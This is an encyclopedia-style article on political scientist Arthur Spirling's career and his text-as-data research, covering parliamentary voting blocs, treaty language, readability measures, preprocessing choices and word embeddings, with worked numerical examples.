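# Arthur Spirling: career, text-as-data methods and research on language models

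## Training, university posts and the field of text as data

Arthur Spirling is a political scientist who develops statistical methods for measuring politics, mainly from writing and speech. He is the Class of 1987 Professor of Politics at Princeton University and, with the psychologist and computer scientist Tom Griffiths, directs the university's new unit for artificial intelligence and data science. He previously taught at Harvard and New York University (NYU). His research subjects include treaties, British parliamentary speeches and leaked diplomatic cables. He has recently also written about large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text that can produce or classify text on instruction.

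### Counting words to measure politics

Political methodology is the branch of political science that develops and tests its statistical methods. Some methodologists study how to sample voters, and others study how to tell whether a policy caused an outcome. Spirling specializes in measurement, which means turning a concept such as power or polarization into a number that other people can check. Nobody can observe polarization directly, so a researcher has to pick something observable, such as how often members of two parties vote the same way, and argue that it varies with polarization.

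Text as data is the statistical analysis of documents as numerical data, usually in collections too large to read. The introduction to *How we do things with words* (Nguyen, Liakata and colleagues, 2019) begins with the example of Reddit, a discussion site that banned several communities in June 2015 under new anti-harassment rules. Chandrasekharan and colleagues later used the ban to study whether closing these "echo chambers" reduced hate speech. This is first a measurement problem, because researchers need a rule for deciding what counts as hate speech in far more posts than a person could read.

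The usual starting point is a table of word counts. Suppose one politician says "We will cut taxes and cut spending" and another says "We will raise spending on schools." A program lists every word that either of them used and counts how often each speaker used it:

| | we | will | cut | taxes | and | spending | raise | on | schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
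| Speech B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each speech is now a row of nine numbers, so a researcher can compare the two with arithmetic. One common measure is cosine similarity. The researcher multiplies the two counts for each word and adds up the results. Only "we," "will" and "spending" occur in both speeches, so the sum is 3. The researcher then divides this sum by the product of the two rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts, which is 3 for speech A and √6, about 2.45, for speech B. The similarity is 3 / (3 × 2.45), or roughly 0.41, on a scale from 0 (no word in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions).

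The number is hard to interpret. If the researcher first removes "we," "will," "and" and "on," on the assumption that such words carry little political meaning, the similarity drops to about 0.24, though the texts themselves are the same. The score then stays above zero only because both politicians use the word "spending," which one wants to cut and the other wants to raise. The score measures shared vocabulary, so anyone who wants to treat it as a measure of agreement on policy needs further evidence. Real collections can have thousands of rows and tens of thousands of columns, but the table has the same structure and presents the same two difficulties.

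### From game theory to measurement

Spirling took two degrees at the London School of Economics, a bachelor's in government and economics and a master's in public administration and public policy, and then spent a period at Nuffield College, Oxford. In 2003 he moved to the United States to begin a doctorate in political science at the University of Rochester. He chose Rochester for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and had not planned to work on text as data. In a 2015 interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, he described Rochester as "famous for a very intense game theory or formal theory sequence."

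He soon found that he preferred the statistical side, particularly the problem of measuring things that people care about intuitively but have never defined well. He gave the example of the common claim that one country is more powerful than another, which people usually make with the United States in mind. He called this claim "very poorly defined," since it could mean that a country has a large army or that it tends to get what it wants in negotiations. He told the interviewer that he "became very interested in the idea of being more formal" about such questions.

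That last phrase suggests a change of task more than a break with game theory. A game theorist can represent a country's bargaining power as a symbol in a model and work out what would follow if it were high or low. The model does not supply the value for an actual country in a given year. Researchers have to estimate that from records of what governments did, and the estimate will depend on which records they choose and how they read them.

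Spirling defended his dissertation, "Three Essays in Political Methodology," in 2008. The Society for Political Methodology, the field's professional association, had given him its dissertation prize the year before.

### Harvard and New York

Harvard's Department of Government hired him in 2008. According to *Arthur Spirling*, a short Columbia University profile, he stayed at Harvard until 2015, first as an assistant professor and then as the John L. Loeb Associate Professor of the Social Sciences. He was also affiliated with Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science (IQSS) and directed its Program on Text Research. Harvard gave him one award for mentoring and another for teaching undergraduates, and the European Political Science Association gave him its "Emerging Scholar" prize for best paper.

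Spirling left after seeing an advertisement on the methodologists' mailing list for a joint position in NYU's Department of Politics and its Center for Data Science. He had long suspected that his work would be better off outside a pure political science department. "In some ways," he told the NYU interviewer, he had more in common with people in data science and statistics than with "the median person in political science." He expected the same of astrophysicists and biostatisticians, whose technical problems, he said, often look very similar to his own. For example, a biologist with a table of patients and genes and a political scientist with a table of speeches and words both have far more columns than they can examine one by one, and both risk finding patterns that are only noise.

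NYU was also part of the Moore-Sloan Data Science Environment, an initiative meant to bring researchers from different departments together around data, and Spirling hoped to "maybe play a leadership role" in it. He planned to teach a graduate course on text analysis in the Center for Data Science that politics students could also take, and he liked the idea that the students could learn from each other. He predicted that the word "interdisciplinary" would become redundant because disciplines would be less sharply defined.

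Spirling gave the interview before he started, so he was describing hopes. He later became deputy director of the Center for Data Science and its director of graduate studies, and he chaired the Moore-Sloan initiative's working group on education and training. In a biography for the EITM Institute, written after he had become a full professor at NYU, he described himself as "heavily involved with administering graduate and undergraduate studies in Data Science." By his account, the clearest change was that he spent much of his time running degree programs in a field whose curriculum was still unsettled. It is harder to trace whether talking to astrophysicists changed his statistical work.

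### Building a field

In 2018 Spirling received the Emerging Scholar Award of the Society for Political Methodology. The selection committee, chaired by Suzanna Linn of Penn State, praised his scholarship, including software he had co-written for handling parliamentary data and preparing texts. It also devoted much of its citation to what it called institution-building.

Part of that was a dataset Spirling had put together on the UK Parliament, covering 100 years of recorded votes, speeches, election results and career paths. The combination matters more than the size, because a researcher who has only speeches can compute a score like the 0.41 above but has little to test it against. If she also has the same politicians' votes and careers, she can check whether members who sound alike also vote alike, or whether they start to sound different once they become ministers.

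He was also a principal investigator on "Computational and Historical Resources on Nations and Organizations for the Social Sciences," a project with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Its researchers were collecting, processing and analyzing millions of US government records on international relations, far too many to read individually, as diplomatic historians have traditionally done in archives. The project's stated aims were to improve the infrastructure for research and teaching across disciplines and to make such data available to other scholars.

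The committee gave equal attention to a conference and an association. Researchers were already using computers to analyze political text when Spirling joined Harvard in 2008, but they were scattered across several disciplines. A timeline in the teaching slides *Intro to Text Analysis* goes back to 1985 for automated event coding, in which a program reads news reports and records who did what to whom. The timeline lists 2005 for political scientists' use of topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur together, on political speeches. Its first entry for a "New Directions in Text" conference is in 2009. It lists 2010 as the year when supervised learning, in which a program learns to label documents from examples labeled by hand, entered the mainstream.

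Spirling helped organize the conference, including its 2013 meeting in London. According to IQSS, the talks there included work on perceptions of US-China relations, media coverage of climate change and British newspapers' portrayal of migrants, and there were also sessions on data mining and cloud computing. The Text as Data Association began in 2015. It is open to members from any discipline, government or industry, and the annual conference is its main event. Spirling was the association's director at the time of the 2018 award.

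The program that Northeastern University published for the 2016 meeting shows this mixture in practice. Over lunch, the political scientist Kenneth Benoit and the computer scientists Lillian Lee and Noah Smith held a roundtable on conferences and publishing, subtitled "An exchange of disciplinary experiences." Computer scientists make their careers largely through conference papers and political scientists through journal articles, so a joint project can easily help the careers of only half its authors. The afternoon session "Measurement" included a paper by Benoit, Kevin Munger and Spirling on gauging political sophistication from the complexity of texts.

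The conference has since moved around American universities. The Text as Data Association's (TADA's) *New Directions in Analyzing Text as Data* lists Stanford, Michigan, Cornell Tech and, in 2023, the University of Massachusetts Amherst among its hosts. Spirling had handed over the directorship by October 2022, when the Text as Data Association (2022) listed Justin Grimmer of Stanford as director and did not list Spirling on the board. The meeting seems to have lapsed after 2023, since TADA's *CfP* (2026), the call for presentations for October 5, 2026, at Berkeley, began "TADA is back!"

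### Princeton

Spirling joined Princeton as a full professor on July 1, 2023. Princeton University's *Board approves seven faculty appointments* lists him "in politics" with data science as his specialty. This is close to the position he had told NYU he wanted eight years earlier, though it is based in a single department.

Spirling's administrative titles at Princeton have changed quickly, and some profiles are out of date. Columbia University still describes him as Princeton's director of graduate studies in politics, but the Princeton University Department of Politics' *Current Faculty* (2026) lists John Kastellec in that role. In August 2025 the department announced that Spirling would be the new director of the Center for Statistics and Machine Learning, the university's focal point for data science teaching and research. According to a June 2026 job advertisement, Princeton University's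 *Lecturer in Data and Intelligent Systems*, a new unit would succeed the center from the 2026–27 academic year. If Spirling took over in autumn 2025, he would have led the center for about a year.

That unit is Data and Intelligent Systems (DaIS), which Spirling and Griffiths lead together. According to Princeton University's *Princeton strengthens its support for AI and data science scholarship* (2026), it has two halves. Princeton AI grew out of the university's AI Lab, and Princeton Statistics and Data Science grew out of the center that Spirling had been due to direct. The statistics half includes an institute for computational science, an initiative for data-driven social science, the graduate certificate and undergraduate minor in statistics and machine learning, and the services of the former Survey Research Center. The AI half was to start two initiatives in the fall of 2026, one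 on AI alignment and safety led by the computer scientist Elad Hazan and one on AI and society led by the sociologist Janet Vertesi and the historian Matt Jones.

Spirling argued for the arrangement on the grounds that data science should be an "equal partner" to AI, so that Princeton could respond "quickly but thoughtfully to the coming revolution in research." The Daily Princetonian's *New data and AI unit quietly absorbs five research units* (2026) reported in July that the survey research director had lost his job in the merger and that some faculty members complained that the university had handled the change with little transparency or consultation.

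Spirling also runs a research program in the Politics department. In May 2026 the department advertised for a postdoctoral researcher to work with him on quantitative methods, possibly including methods for LLMs and the impact of AI on society. It asked for strong computational skills and, ideally, experience of working with language models "either locally or via API" (on the researcher's own machines or through a connection to a company's) (Princeton University, *Postdoctoral Research Associate*, 2026).

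## Measuring power, party division and plain speech from political records

Spirling's early work on the House of Commons used votes rather than text. Votes can mislead, although they seem easier to analyze because each one is already a yes or a no with a name attached. The reason they can mislead also matters in his later work on speeches.

### Rebels and loyalists in the House of Commons

Researchers who study the US Congress often place legislators on a line from left to right using only their votes. The usual model gives each legislator a position on the line and each bill two positions, one for passing it and one for leaving things as they are. Legislators tend to vote for whichever is closer to their own position. A program then searches for the positions that best fit all the votes, so legislators who often vote together end up near each other.

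The method assumes that people vote for what they prefer. At Westminster, the opposition votes against most government bills simply to oppose the government. Suppose a Labour government proposes a modest rise in public spending. The Conservatives vote no because they think the rise is too large, and a left-wing Labour MP votes no because she thinks it is too small. Because their votes are identical, the program moves her toward the Conservatives. In *UK OC OK?* (2006), Spirling and Iain McLean, a political scientist at Nuffield College, Oxford, used simulations and qualitative evidence to show that one such method, Optimal Classification, ranks modern MPs misleadingly for this reason.

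Spirling and Quinn (2009), in *Identifying Intra-Party Voting Blocs in the UK House of Commons*, gave a vivid example from Tony Blair's first term (1997–2001). Spirling and Kevin Quinn, then at Berkeley's law school, ran the votes of all Labour and Conservative MPs through three standard methods. The positions below come from NOMINATE, a method widely used for Congress:

| MP | Known position | Estimated position (low = left) |
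|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Corbyn | Labour left, the party's most frequent rebel | −0.56 |
| Dennis Skinner | Labour left, frequent rebel | −0.60 |
| John Prescott | Labour's deputy leader | −0.85 |
| Giles Radice | Labour loyalist and early party reformer | −0.90 |
| William Hague | Conservative leader | 0.90 |

All three methods placed Corbyn closer than Radice to Hague. Rotating or stretching the scale afterwards does not correct this, because the scale measures support for the government.

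Spirling and Quinn sort Labour MPs into blocs that vote alike, rather than placing them along a line. After removing unanimous votes, they had 424 MPs and 198 votes. Their model represents each bloc as a list of 198 probabilities of voting "aye" and assumes that most of these are close to 0 or 1, so that members of a bloc nearly always vote the same way. They do not fix the number of blocs in advance. A program repeatedly reassigns MPs, either to an existing bloc with a similar record or to a new one, and it favors large blocs over small ones. Spirling and Quinn ran 510,000 rounds, discarded the first 10,000 and kept every hundredth grouping after that. About 88 percent of the remaining 5,000 groupings had 11 or 12 blocs. The share of groupings that put two MPs together is an estimate of the probability that they belong together.

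The loyalists made up about 60 percent of the party. Corbyn was grouped with other members of the left-wing Socialist Campaign Group, who had opposed cuts to benefits for lone parents and disabled people. Kate Hoey was in a separate bloc that worried about gun laws punishing sporting shooters, and she also supported fox hunting. A simple count of rebellions could make two such blocs look alike. Some blocs were about equally close to the loyalists but differed greatly in how close they were to Corbyn's group, so one scale of loyalty could not describe the party.

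The number of blocs deserves less weight than their membership, because at least two contained only one MP and were hardly factions. The method also doesn't order the blocs from left to right, so it cannot show how far apart they are on policy. Researchers can get an ordering by asking people instead of using votes, as in a ranking of MPs discussed by PoliticsHome, but the respondents there seem to have assumed that ethnic minority MPs were further left than they are.

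### The terms of treaties with American Indians

In his treaty study, Spirling returned to a question that had interested him as a student: how to tell that one side is more powerful than another. The United States signed almost 600 treaties and similar agreements with American Indian tribes. Historians often treat 1871 as the turning point. According to American Indian magazine's *1871*, Congress ended formal treaty-making that year and declared that it would no longer recognize any tribe as an independent nation. Later agreements needed the consent of the House of Representatives as well as the Senate. The terms of the agreements should have changed after 1871 if institutions shape bargains, or when the balance of power changed if relative power matters more.

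For *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians* (2012), Spirling had to convert documents from 1784 to 1911 into machine-readable text and then compare their language. Word counts are a poor basis for this comparison because they ignore word order. "The tribe cedes land to the United States" and "The United States cedes land to the tribe" contain the same words, so their cosine similarity is 1. Spirling had already worked on this problem and gave a 2010 talk, *It's the way that you say it*, about adding word order to the classification of political texts.

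One solution is a string kernel, which compares texts by the short runs of characters they share. With runs of five characters, counting spaces, the first sentence contains "ibe c" (from "tribe cedes") and the second does not. Each sentence has 37 different runs, and they share 33 of them, so the similarity falls to 33/37, or about 0.89. The method captures some word order without analyzing grammar, though 0.89 is still a high score for two sentences with opposite meanings. It works better for treaties than this example suggests, because the land nearly always changed hands in the same direction.

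Six hundred documents make about 180,000 pairs. A scaling method reduces these comparisons to one number per treaty, so that treaties with similar language get similar numbers. To work out what the numbers measured, Spirling used well-known examples from historical texts to identify the two ends of the scale, and checked it against the words in the treaties. He concluded that it measured how harsh the treaties were, in terms of the land and resources that tribes had to give up.

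The average treaty moved toward the harsh end in the 1820s, about 50 years before the 1871 reform. In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, a summary for the journal's website, Spirling (2014) found little evidence that the reform had made a difference in practice. He concluded that when one side has overwhelming economic and military power, institutions have little effect on what the weaker party gets.

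The dates are good evidence that 1871 was not when terms worsened, but weaker evidence about institutions in general. If treaties were already close to the harsh end of the scale by then, even an important reform had little room to make them worse. The United States was growing stronger in the 1820s, but it may also have wanted more land. Both would produce harsher treaties, and the language of the treaties alone cannot separate their effects. The scale also measures what the treaties required, and the government did not always deliver what it had promised in return.

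### Speaking to new voters

The Second Reform Act of 1867 doubled the British electorate, and the new voters were generally poorer and less educated than the old ones. In his 2016 study *Democratization and Linguistic Complexity*, Spirling proposed that cabinet ministers had a stronger incentive than other MPs to appeal to these voters, and would therefore use simpler language in debates. He tested this on over half a million speeches given between the Great Reform Act of 1832 and the First World War. Ministers' English could have become plainer just because everyone's did, so the evidence has to come from a change in the gap between ministers and other MPs.

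Studies of this kind need a score for simplicity, and the best-known is the Flesch Reading Ease:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. A speech with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores 206.835 − 20.3 − 126.9, or about 59.6. At 30 words and 1.6 syllables, the score is 206.835 − 30.45 − 135.36, or about 41.0. Rudolf Flesch published the formula in 1948. He used regression to find the weights for sentence length and syllables per word, based on the school grade at which children could answer at least 75 percent of the questions about a set of passages.

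The speeches supported Spirling's hypothesis. In *Measuring and Explaining Political Sophistication through Textual Complexity*, Benoit, Munger and Spirling (2019) later summarized the result as a democratizing effect of the reform on elite speeches.

The main weakness is that the people who wrote down and edited the debates had to decide where MPs' sentences ended. An editor who turns two 30-word sentences into three 20-word ones raises the Flesch score by about 10 points without changing a word. Compilers of Hansard, the parliamentary record, relied heavily on newspaper reports for much of the nineteenth century, and their habits changed. The language was changing too, and Hiltunen, Räikkönen and Tyrkkö (2020) studied a broad tendency toward informality in the parliamentary record. Either trend could explain a growing gap between ministers and other MPs only if it affected the two groups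 differently, for example if reporters took down ministers' speeches more fully or edited them differently.

The incentive should also vary between constituencies today. *Making comprehensible speeches when your constituents need it* (Lin and Osnabrügge, 2018) built on Spirling's study to examine whether an MP's type of constituency affects how simply the MP speaks.

### Asking people which passage is easier

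A readability formula fitted to schoolchildren in the 1940s is an odd way to measure political language meant for adults. Its scores also have no natural unit, so the difference between a presidential address that scores 70 and one that scores 75 has no clear meaning. Kenneth Benoit, Kevin Munger and Spirling replaced the fixed formula with a model based on people's judgments.

The researchers cut presidents' State of the Union addresses into passages of one or two sentences and showed them in pairs to paid workers on a crowdsourcing site. The workers chose which of the two was easier to understand, a task that people find much simpler than rating passages on a scale. The researchers collected 19,810 comparisons and dropped the answers of workers who got too many test questions wrong.

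They then treated the comparisons as matches in a tournament. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each passage a strength, here its easiness, and predicts the winner from the difference between two strengths. If passages *i* and *j* have easiness *a* and *b*, the probability that people will find *i* easier is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). In one example from the paper, a passage from Bill Clinton's 1999 address has an easiness of −2.64 and one from George W. Bush's 2005 address has −2.93, so the probability that Clinton's is easier is about 0.57. This probability is much more informative than two scores on a scale without units.

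To score new texts, the researchers tested 22 features that might make a passage easy to read and settled on four: sentence length, word length, the proportion of nouns and the rarity of the least common word. They measured rarity decade by decade from Google Books, because a word such as "husbandry" was far more familiar to readers in the 1790s than it is now. The Flesch formula scores an 1889 sentence by Grover Cleveland as easier than a sentence about parents' responsibility for education from Barack Obama's 2009 address. The new model improves on this by marking Cleveland's sentence down for the rare word "cession."

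The original Flesch formula predicted 71.9 percent of the workers' choices, where guessing would give 50. Keeping its two variables but fitting new weights to the political passages raised the figure to 73.7 percent, and the full model reached 74.1 percent. Most of the improvement came from refitting the old formula, as Benoit and colleagues acknowledged, and the uncertainty ranges for the refitted and full models overlap. The comparison may slightly favor Flesch, because the researchers chose some of the test questions from pairs with very different Flesch scores, and removing workers who failed them would tend to leave those who agreed with the formula. Warburton and Brookes (2025), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, also found that Flesch–Kincaid, a close relative of the formula, was a poorer indicator of readability than newer linguistic measures.

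The model's estimates for whole addresses confirm that the State of the Union has become easier to understand since the eighteenth century. They give much less support to the complaint that presidents have dumbed it down in recent decades, since the estimates for some addresses in the early 2000s overlap with those from the early 1950s. The shift from written to spoken addresses may explain part of the long trend. In seven of the years between 1945 and 1980, presidents delivered both a written and a spoken address on the same topics on the same day. The probability that the spoken one was easier to understand ranged from about 0.54 to 0.64.

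The model's biggest limitation is that it measures how hard a text is to read, although the paper's title refers to sophistication. A president can use common words in short sentences and still be unclear, while a good academic writer can explain a difficult idea simply. The researchers conceded that their model would probably not place these two correctly on the same scale. The same three researchers later extended their measurements to Supreme Court rulings, the Congressional Record and executive orders in a chapter titled *Dumbing down?*

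### Telling the parties apart

Spirling studied the Commons again with Andrew Peterson, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Geneva, to measure how polarized the Labour and Conservative parties had been over time, meaning how far apart their positions were on average. Votes could not show this, for the reasons Spirling and McLean had given, so Peterson and Spirling (2018) used speeches in *Classification Accuracy as a Substantive Quantity of Interest*. They reasoned that if a program can easily tell from the words which party a speaker belongs to, the parties are far apart.

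They had 3,573,778 speeches from 1935 to 2013. For each parliamentary session, they turned every speech into word frequencies over a fixed vocabulary of 24,726 words and trained four standard classifiers on speeches labeled with the speaker's party. The classifiers then estimated the probability that each remaining speech came from a Conservative. The researchers averaged these probabilities over each MP's speeches and predicted that the MP was Conservative if the average was at least one half and Labour otherwise. For each session, they used the classifier with the highest accuracy, meaning the share of MPs whose party it predicted correctly.

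Peterson and Spirling used the program's accuracy, normally a measure of the program itself, to measure party division in Parliament. This requires the program to work equally well in every session. They therefore tried a more powerful classifier, which raised average accuracy from 0.74 to 0.80 but showed the same ups and downs over time. That makes it less likely that the pattern comes from a quirk of the simpler programs. They also simulated parliaments in which they controlled how much the parties' vocabularies differed. Accuracy rose with the difference, as it should, but when more than about 60 percent of the words had nothing to do with party, the parties began to look more similar than they were.

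In the real speeches, accuracy fell to its lowest point during the Second World War and rose slowly through the postwar decades. It jumped when Margaret Thatcher took office in 1979, peaked around 1987 and fell sharply around 2001. A statistical test found sudden changes in September 1948, November 1978 and June 2001. By the end of the period, the Commons was about as polarized as in the mid-1960s, the middle of what historians call the postwar consensus.

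This fits the usual history well, but fits the parties' manifestos less well. Peterson and Spirling described the correlation between their measure and the left–right distance between manifestos as "reasonable," but it was only about 0.16, so a linear relationship accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation. That is close to no match, although a perfect one would be surprising because manifestos and speeches serve different purposes.

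Accuracy could also rise without the parties moving further apart, and the researchers pointed to differences in topic as one reason. If Labour MPs talk about mines and Conservatives about farms, a program can separate them even when they agree about both. The measure works best when the two sides discuss the same subject in different words, and the researchers advised users to inspect the words the program uses to tell the parties apart.

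MPs' personal habits could have a similar effect. If an MP often names her constituency and her speeches are split between the training and test sets, the program can get her party right by recognizing her. Longer sessions could also improve its accuracy, since they supply more speeches to train on and more to average for each MP.

The difference between government and opposition, which spoiled the analysis of votes, is also a problem here. Ministers answer questions and defend their departments, while opposition MPs question and criticize them. In an ordinary session only one of the two parties has ministers, so ministerial language also identifies a party. When Labour joined Winston Churchill's coalition in 1940, both parties had ministers and this clue became much less useful. Accuracy would have dropped even if no MP's views had changed, so the wartime low is weaker evidence for the method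 than it looks.

The same argument does not easily explain the 1979 jump, because one party was in government and the other in opposition both before and after it. A stricter test would leave out ministers, train the program on some MPs and test it on others, and compare only speeches from the same debates. If the jump still appeared after all three changes, polarization would be a much more secure explanation.

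## Methods for preparing texts and comparing the meanings of words

Peterson and Spirling had to decide which words to count before they could classify speeches in the Commons. Every analysis of this kind begins with such decisions, and readers of the finished article cannot easily tell whether different choices would have changed the result. Several of Spirling's papers give other researchers tools to check this.

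### Seven choices before the analysis

Researchers call these decisions preprocessing. Matthew Denny, then at Pennsylvania State University, and Spirling studied seven of them:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Remove punctuation | "Order!" becomes "Order" |
| Remove numbers | "Clause 28" becomes "Clause" |
| Put everything in lower case | "Labour" the party and "labour" the activity become one word |
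| Reduce words to their stems | "Taxes," "taxed" and "taxing" all become "tax" |
| Remove very common words | "The" and "of" disappear |
| Remove very rare words | A word found in under 1 percent of documents disappears |
| Add short phrases | "National debt" counts as a term alongside its two words |

A researcher can say yes or no to each, so there are 2^7 = 128 versions of the same collection.

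The version can determine which texts look alike. Suppose a third politician, C, joins the two whose short speeches, A and B, were compared earlier, and says "Schools need spending and schools need taxes." The cosine similarities are:

| Pair | All words | Without "we," "will," "and" and "on" |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| B and C | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| A and C | 0.30 | 0.26 |

A and B go from the most similar pair to the least similar.

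In supervised learning, a researcher can try several ways of preprocessing the texts and keep the one that best reproduces the hand-assigned labels. Unsupervised methods look for patterns without labeled examples, so the researcher can't choose this way. Denny and Spirling (2018), in *Text Preprocessing For Unsupervised Learning*, argued that substantive theory is usually too vague to guide the choice, and that advice from supervised work does not necessarily carry over. In one of their examples, a scaling program placed British party manifestos on a line according to their vocabulary, and the order of the manifestos depended on the preprocessing. Two researchers using the same manifestos and the same model could therefore disagree about how a party had moved between elections.

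Denny and Spirling wrote a program, preText, to warn researchers of this. It creates all 128 versions and, within each, ranks the pairs of documents from closest to furthest, as in the small table above. It then checks how far the ranks move from one version to another, concentrating on the pairs that move most. A version gets a high score if its ranking is unusual compared with the others. A regression then estimates how much each of the seven choices raises or lowers the score. For the first ten US presidential inaugural addresses, for example, removing common words makes the results more typical and removing punctuation makes them less so.

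The researcher should still begin with the version that makes most sense for her question. She then repeats the analysis with every combination of the choices that preText flags. If it flags two, she runs four versions instead of 128 and can report whether her conclusion holds in all of them.

A high score indicates that a version is unusual, but an unusual version can still be the right one. The score also depends on distances between documents, so it cannot guarantee that a more complicated model's conclusions will be stable. The repeated analyses are therefore more important than the score. The program can take hours to process a few hundred documents, so anyone with millions of speeches would have to test a sample. It also covers only these seven choices. None of preText's 128 versions would have preserved the runs of characters that cross from one word to the next, which Spirling's treaty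 study relied on.

### Words as lists of numbers

A table of word counts also does not show which words have similar meanings, however the text is preprocessed. Each word has its own column, so "immigrant" is as different from "migrant" as it is from "fish." Word embeddings avoid this problem by representing each word as a list of numbers, or vector, based on the words that appear near it.

A program can compare the animals in the sentences "cows eat grass," "sheep eat grass" and "lions eat meat" by counting how often "eat," "grass" and "meat" occur within two words of each animal's name. Cows and sheep both get (1, 1, 0), and lions get (1, 0, 1). The cosine similarity is 1 between cows and sheep and 0.5 between cows and lions, so neighboring words alone are enough to reflect a difference between the animals. If the program counted only adjacent words, it would count "eat" once for each animal,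 and all three would have identical counts.

Word embeddings usually have between 100 and 500 numbers each. GloVe, a widely used method, starts by counting how often words appear near each other in a very large body of text, then finds shorter vectors that preserve most of the pattern in those counts. The individual numbers no longer correspond to particular neighboring words, but words that appear near similar words still have similar vectors.

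A political scientist who uses embeddings has to decide how many neighboring words to look at, how long to make the vectors, and whether to train them on her own texts or download ready-made ones. In *Word Embeddings* (2019), Spirling and Pedro Rodriguez, then a doctoral student at NYU, tested these decisions on about 1.4 million speeches and other documents from the US Congress. They tried windows of 1, 6, 12, 24 and 48 words on each side and vectors of 50, 100, 200, 300 and 450 numbers, for 25 combinations in all. They trained each combination ten times because training begins from random numbers, so the same settings can give different results.

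Larger windows and longer vectors fitted the text better, but the gains were small beyond about six words and 300 numbers, and the largest models took more than three hours each on eight processor cores. Spirling and Rodriguez therefore recommended the popular setting of six words and 300 numbers, and advised against combining very small windows with short vectors. They found much the same pattern in speeches from the British, Spanish and German parliaments, with some exceptions in German and in the much smaller collection of State of the Union addresses. They published the final version of *Word Embeddings* in 2022 and described the results as "generally robust" to these choices.

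Good fit is only part of what a researcher needs, because a model can predict words well and still produce associations that make no sense to people. Spirling and Rodriguez devised a test inspired by Alan Turing's imitation game:

1. They chose ten political words: democracy, freedom, equality, justice, immigration, abortion, welfare, taxes, republican and democrat.
2. They paid 100 people online to write down ten associations for each word, and kept the ten that people mentioned most often.
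3. They took the ten words closest to each political word in the model.
4. They showed other people, about 135 for each comparison, one of the ten words with an association from people and one from the model, and asked which fitted better.

The score is the share of choices that went to the model, divided by one half. A score of 1 means that the judges liked both sources equally, and 0.86 means that they picked the model's word 43 percent of the time. Embeddings trained on the congressional speeches averaged 0.69. Ready-made GloVe embeddings, trained on Wikipedia and news reports, averaged 0.86, although the working paper gives 80 percent in its closing advice.

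Spirling and Rodriguez advised that ready-made embeddings are reasonable for present-day political texts, with an exception for unusual collections, such as one in Old English. They recommended that researchers who train their own embeddings do so several times and average the distances between words. The vectors themselves should not be averaged, because each training run arranges the words in a different space.

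The human test probably favors the ready-made embeddings. The judges chose the better association for a word in general, without seeing any speeches. If members of Congress use "welfare" in a peculiar way, embeddings trained on their speeches should reflect that, and ordinary people might rate them lower for it. The ready-made embeddings were trained on encyclopedia articles and news, which are probably closer to how the judges use words. Spirling and Rodriguez did find that the two kinds of embedding agreed about as well on Republican speeches as on Democratic ones, which is some reassurance. But the test is better at detecting nonsense than at showing whether a model has captured how a particular group speaks.

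### One vector for each use of a word

Ready-made embeddings give each word a single vector, so they cannot show whether Republicans and Democrats use "immigration" differently. A researcher could train separate embeddings on each party's speeches and then align them, but this needs many examples, and some terms are rare. In some years of the 1980s, members of the British Parliament mentioned the "special relationship" with the United States fewer than twenty times.

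Rodriguez, Spirling and Stewart (2023), in *Embedding Regression*, solved this by using ready-made vectors for the words around a term. Brandon Stewart, a sociologist at Princeton, had helped develop the underlying technique, à la carte embedding, in 2018. The 2023 paper explains it with two sentences from an imaginary politician's memoirs. In one, the politician and his colleagues "voted on the bill and it passed." In the other, they run up "a huge wine bill to be paid" by their host.

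The first step is to average the vectors of the three words on each side of "bill." If each vector has only three numbers, the average is (0.12, 0.50, 0.40) in the example about a law and (0.35, −0.38, −0.24) in the example about a restaurant.

These averages are not yet good embeddings. Words such as "the," "and" and "to" surround nearly everything, so they pull every average in the same direction. The second step is therefore to multiply the average by a square table of numbers, the matrix **A**, which reduces the influence of these shared directions. In the example this gives:

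| Use of "bill" | Average of its neighbors | After multiplying by **A** | A nearby word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law | (0.12, 0.50, 0.40) | (3.22, 3.42, 2.73) | legislation (3.11, 2.52, 3.38) |
| The restaurant | (0.35, −0.38, −0.24) | (−1.91, −1.58, −0.62) | dollars (−1.92, −1.54, −0.60) |

To find **A**, the researcher uses a large body of text in which the correct answers are already known. Each word *w* there has a ready-made vector **v** and an average **u** of the vectors around all its uses. A program searches for the matrix that brings **Au** as close as possible to **v** across the whole vocabulary, by minimizing

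Σ log(*n*) × ‖**v** − **Au**‖²

where *n* is the number of times the word occurs. The logarithm gives more weight to common words, whose vectors are more reliable. This is an ordinary regression problem, and the researcher has to solve it only once. After that, each new use of a word needs one average and one multiplication.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether a single use of a word is enough to identify its sense. They drew 400 uses of "Trump," the person, and 400 of "trump," the verb or card-playing term, from New York Times articles and used a program to divide them into two groups. Their method separated the two senses almost as well as RoBERTa, a much more complex language model, but simple averages without **A** did slightly better than both. The simple averages were closest mainly to common words such as "the," while the vectors corrected with **A** were close to words about the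 president or card games. The test therefore supports using **A** to make the vectors interpretable, but provides no evidence that it helps tell uses apart.

### Equality in 1855 and 2005

Emma Rodman used headlines and short summaries of news articles to study how the meaning of "equality" changed between 1855 and 2016. The data were sparse, with only 71 documents in the first 25-year period. Her best method trained a model on each period in turn, starting from the results of the one before. When Rodriguez and colleagues reanalyzed the data, repeating this method took about five hours on an eight-core machine. Their own method took a few milliseconds and followed Rodman's hand-coded benchmark about as closely.

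The new method also gave much clearer associations. For the earliest period, the words closest to "equality" in Rodman's model were "of," "the," "and," "in" and "to." With the new method, the closest words reflected the main disputes over equality at the time. They included "abolition," "slavery" and "amendment" for the earliest period, and were "gender," "gays," "lesbians," "transgender" and "lgbt" for the period from 2005.

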